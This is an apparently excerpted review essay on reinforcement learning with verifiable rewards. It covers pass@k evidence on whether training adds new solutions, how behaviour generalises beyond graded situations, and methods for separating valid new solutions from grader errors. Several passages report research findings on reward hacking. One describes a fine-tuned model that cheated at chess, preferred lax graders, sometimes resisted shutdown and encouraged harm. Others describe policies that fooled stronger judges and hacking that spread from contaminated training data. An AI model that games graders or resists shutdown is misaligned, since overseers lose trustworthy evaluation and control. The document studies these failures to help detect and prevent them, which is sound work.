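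Some of this ability may just be presenting answers correctly. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accepted the right answer in any box in a model's response, and the original model's scores rose on every benchmark. A developer who wants to know what a model learned from a grader should therefore train a control model with random rewards and test both models on problems newer than their pretraining data.

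### Training that finds more solutions

Chen and colleagues argue that a falling average pass@256 can hide newly solved problems. In their experiments, the model tried each training problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate *p* is 1/8, and pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)<sup>256</sup>, which is almost exactly 1. More training on this problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it no longer solves some other problems.

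This happened when Chen and colleagues trained for a long time. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. This variant gave failed answers a negative reward, so the model could learn from them without having seen a correct one.

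The common form of RLVR can't learn from such problems, because when all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, all eight attempts will fail about 92% of the time.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained each model in three rounds. In each round, they chose 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher supplied the new reasoning, this result also supports Yue and colleagues' finding that copying can add solutions.

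*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) changed the grader instead, for programming tasks that the original model had not solved in any sampled attempt. Training failed when the grader rewarded only programs that passed every test. With partial credit for each test passed, progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. When the grader then went back to requiring a full pass, the model eventually found the key strategy, and pass@*k* rose by nearly 100 percentage points. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make previously unreachable solutions reliable, but the result depended on tests that could measure partial progress.

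Larger models also seem to gain something early in training. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model whose pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call these stages "discovery" and "sharpening", but still expect pretraining to set a firm upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning directly from a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. If the model had first been trained to copy correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made its existing solutions more likely. This could partly explain why studies that start from different kinds of model disagree.

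### Where the dispute stands

By November 2026, much of the disagreement was about what should count as new. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that changing the probability of existing solutions can't explain every gain, because reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills it already has but may never have put together. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the training improves behaviour by changing a model's final outputs, while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same. Both could be true, because a model could learn to combine skills without changing how it represents mistakes.

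Entirely new strategies seem harder to learn. In one part of *OMEGA* (2025), training raised accuracy on polygon rotation problems by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But on problems that required a different strategy from the training problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings, and in one setting it started unusually high and fell.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing rewards therefore seems mainly to make models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find. Reinforcement learning can add new solutions when partial credit, a teacher or easier related problems give it something to reinforce. Most of the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger models that have solved open problems.

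A developer can count how many problems a model learned to solve during training and how many it lost the ability to solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting these losses as well as the final score. In its experiments on one model family, a method designed to preserve varied answers helped mostly by keeping the model able to solve problems it could solve before training. An average score would have hidden this.

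### Situations that no grader scored

A developer can test a new solution before rewarding it. But the model will also be used in situations where nobody graded its behaviour, and rules that earned the same reward in training may lead to different actions there.

Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known example from Langosco and colleagues, in which a video game agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. The grader made no mistakes, since it rewarded only collecting the coin, but running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level. A better grader would not have helped, but moving the coin in some of the levels would have made the two behaviours earn different rewards.

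A model can also learn a broader rule than its developers intended to reward. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,073 short dialogues in which an assistant exploited a flawed measure of quality, for example by using phrases that earned points without doing the task well. They filtered out dialogues with harmful content. The trained model then tried to cheat in new settings, including in 94% of chess games, but it succeeded only 8% of the time when told to cheat at chess. It also preferred graders who were likely to overlook poor work. It sometimes resisted being shut down or encouraged users to harm people, although the dialogues contained neither behaviour.

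Training only on the coding dialogues did not produce this wider misbehaviour, so the variety of the examples mattered. The model also learned from finished examples rather than discovering an exploit through reinforcement learning. Some models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone have shown no egregious misalignment. The Olmo model mentioned earlier did become broadly misaligned, but it had first trained on synthetic documents. Earlier safety training might stop hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour, or a model trained almost entirely on programming tasks might cheat only on similar tasks.

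Good behaviour may spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning. The added conversations tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in fields including health, law and engineering. A comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computation, but without these conversations.

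The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking, health and other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues then varied the fields covered by the training data. Training only on health conversations improved behaviour outside health, and training without any health or science conversations still improved scores on health tests. The model therefore can't simply have memorised how to behave in each field. But the benchmarks overlap in what they measure, and the count of 44 doesn't reflect how large each improvement was.

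The improvements also survived some attempts to undo them. Prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on the model trained on beneficial traits, while prompts for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, the behaviour of the one with beneficial training worsened far less outside medicine. However, the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of the resistance.

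These results show that behaviour can generalise well beyond what a grader scored, but not why. The model may have become more honest in general, or it may have learned that evaluators reward honesty and recognised the benchmarks as evaluations. Changing the model's beliefs about what evaluators reward, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, could help distinguish these explanations.

### Telling a new solution from a grader error

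When an output passes the grader but looks unlike any known solution, the developer has to find out whether it is a valid new solution or a grading mistake. The developer should also check rejected outputs, since the grader may have rejected a valid new solution. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. These were most often rejected because the checker failed to handle a difference in language, formatting or notation.

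The first step is to check the solution without relying on the grader's verdict. For a program, the developer can write a slow but simple solution and compare its outputs with the original program's on thousands of random inputs. For a formal proof, an expert can compare the formal statement with the original problem and check whether the statement's assumptions contradict each other. If they do, the proof checker will accept a proof of anything. An expert can judge an essay or a piece of advice without seeing the grader's score.

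A second grader can help when such checks are too expensive to run on every output. Suppose half of the unusual outputs that pass the first grader are valid, and the second grader accepts 90% of these. If it accepts only 20% of the invalid ones, the probability that an output is valid when both graders accept it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

But if the second grader shares most of the first one's errors and accepts 80% of the invalid outputs, the probability is only 0.53, barely higher than before. Shared errors are a real risk. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against a reasoning judge learned to produce outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate it.

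Disagreement between graders doesn't show that a solution is wrong either. Researchers extended the tests for a set of programming problems and found that the original tests had accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that the new tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so always trusting the stricter tests would have meant rejecting many valid solutions.

A developer can test what an output's success depends on by changing something that should make no difference, such as the wording. One policy was trained against a model that scored each step of its reasoning, and 43% of its gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers, so that part of the gain had come from style. On a logic benchmark, trained models listed the correct label for each example instead of finding the rule behind the labels. A checker detected this shortcut by also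 testing their answers on a version of the task with the same structure but different names, because a real rule still works when the names change.

The developer should then change something that does matter, such as a program's inputs or the position of the coin. The tests should be new to the policy, because a policy trained on them may learn to pass those specific tests.

The developer also has to repeat these checks during training. In one set of measurements, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A check on the weak model's outputs alone would therefore have greatly overestimated the judge's accuracy on the strong model's outputs.

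If the new solution is valid, the developer can change the grader to accept others like it. If it exploits an error in the grader, the developer should fix the error and remove similar outputs from any data used to train later models, because even a small number can matter. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on data in which 1.2% of examples contained reward hacking. Two of them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.
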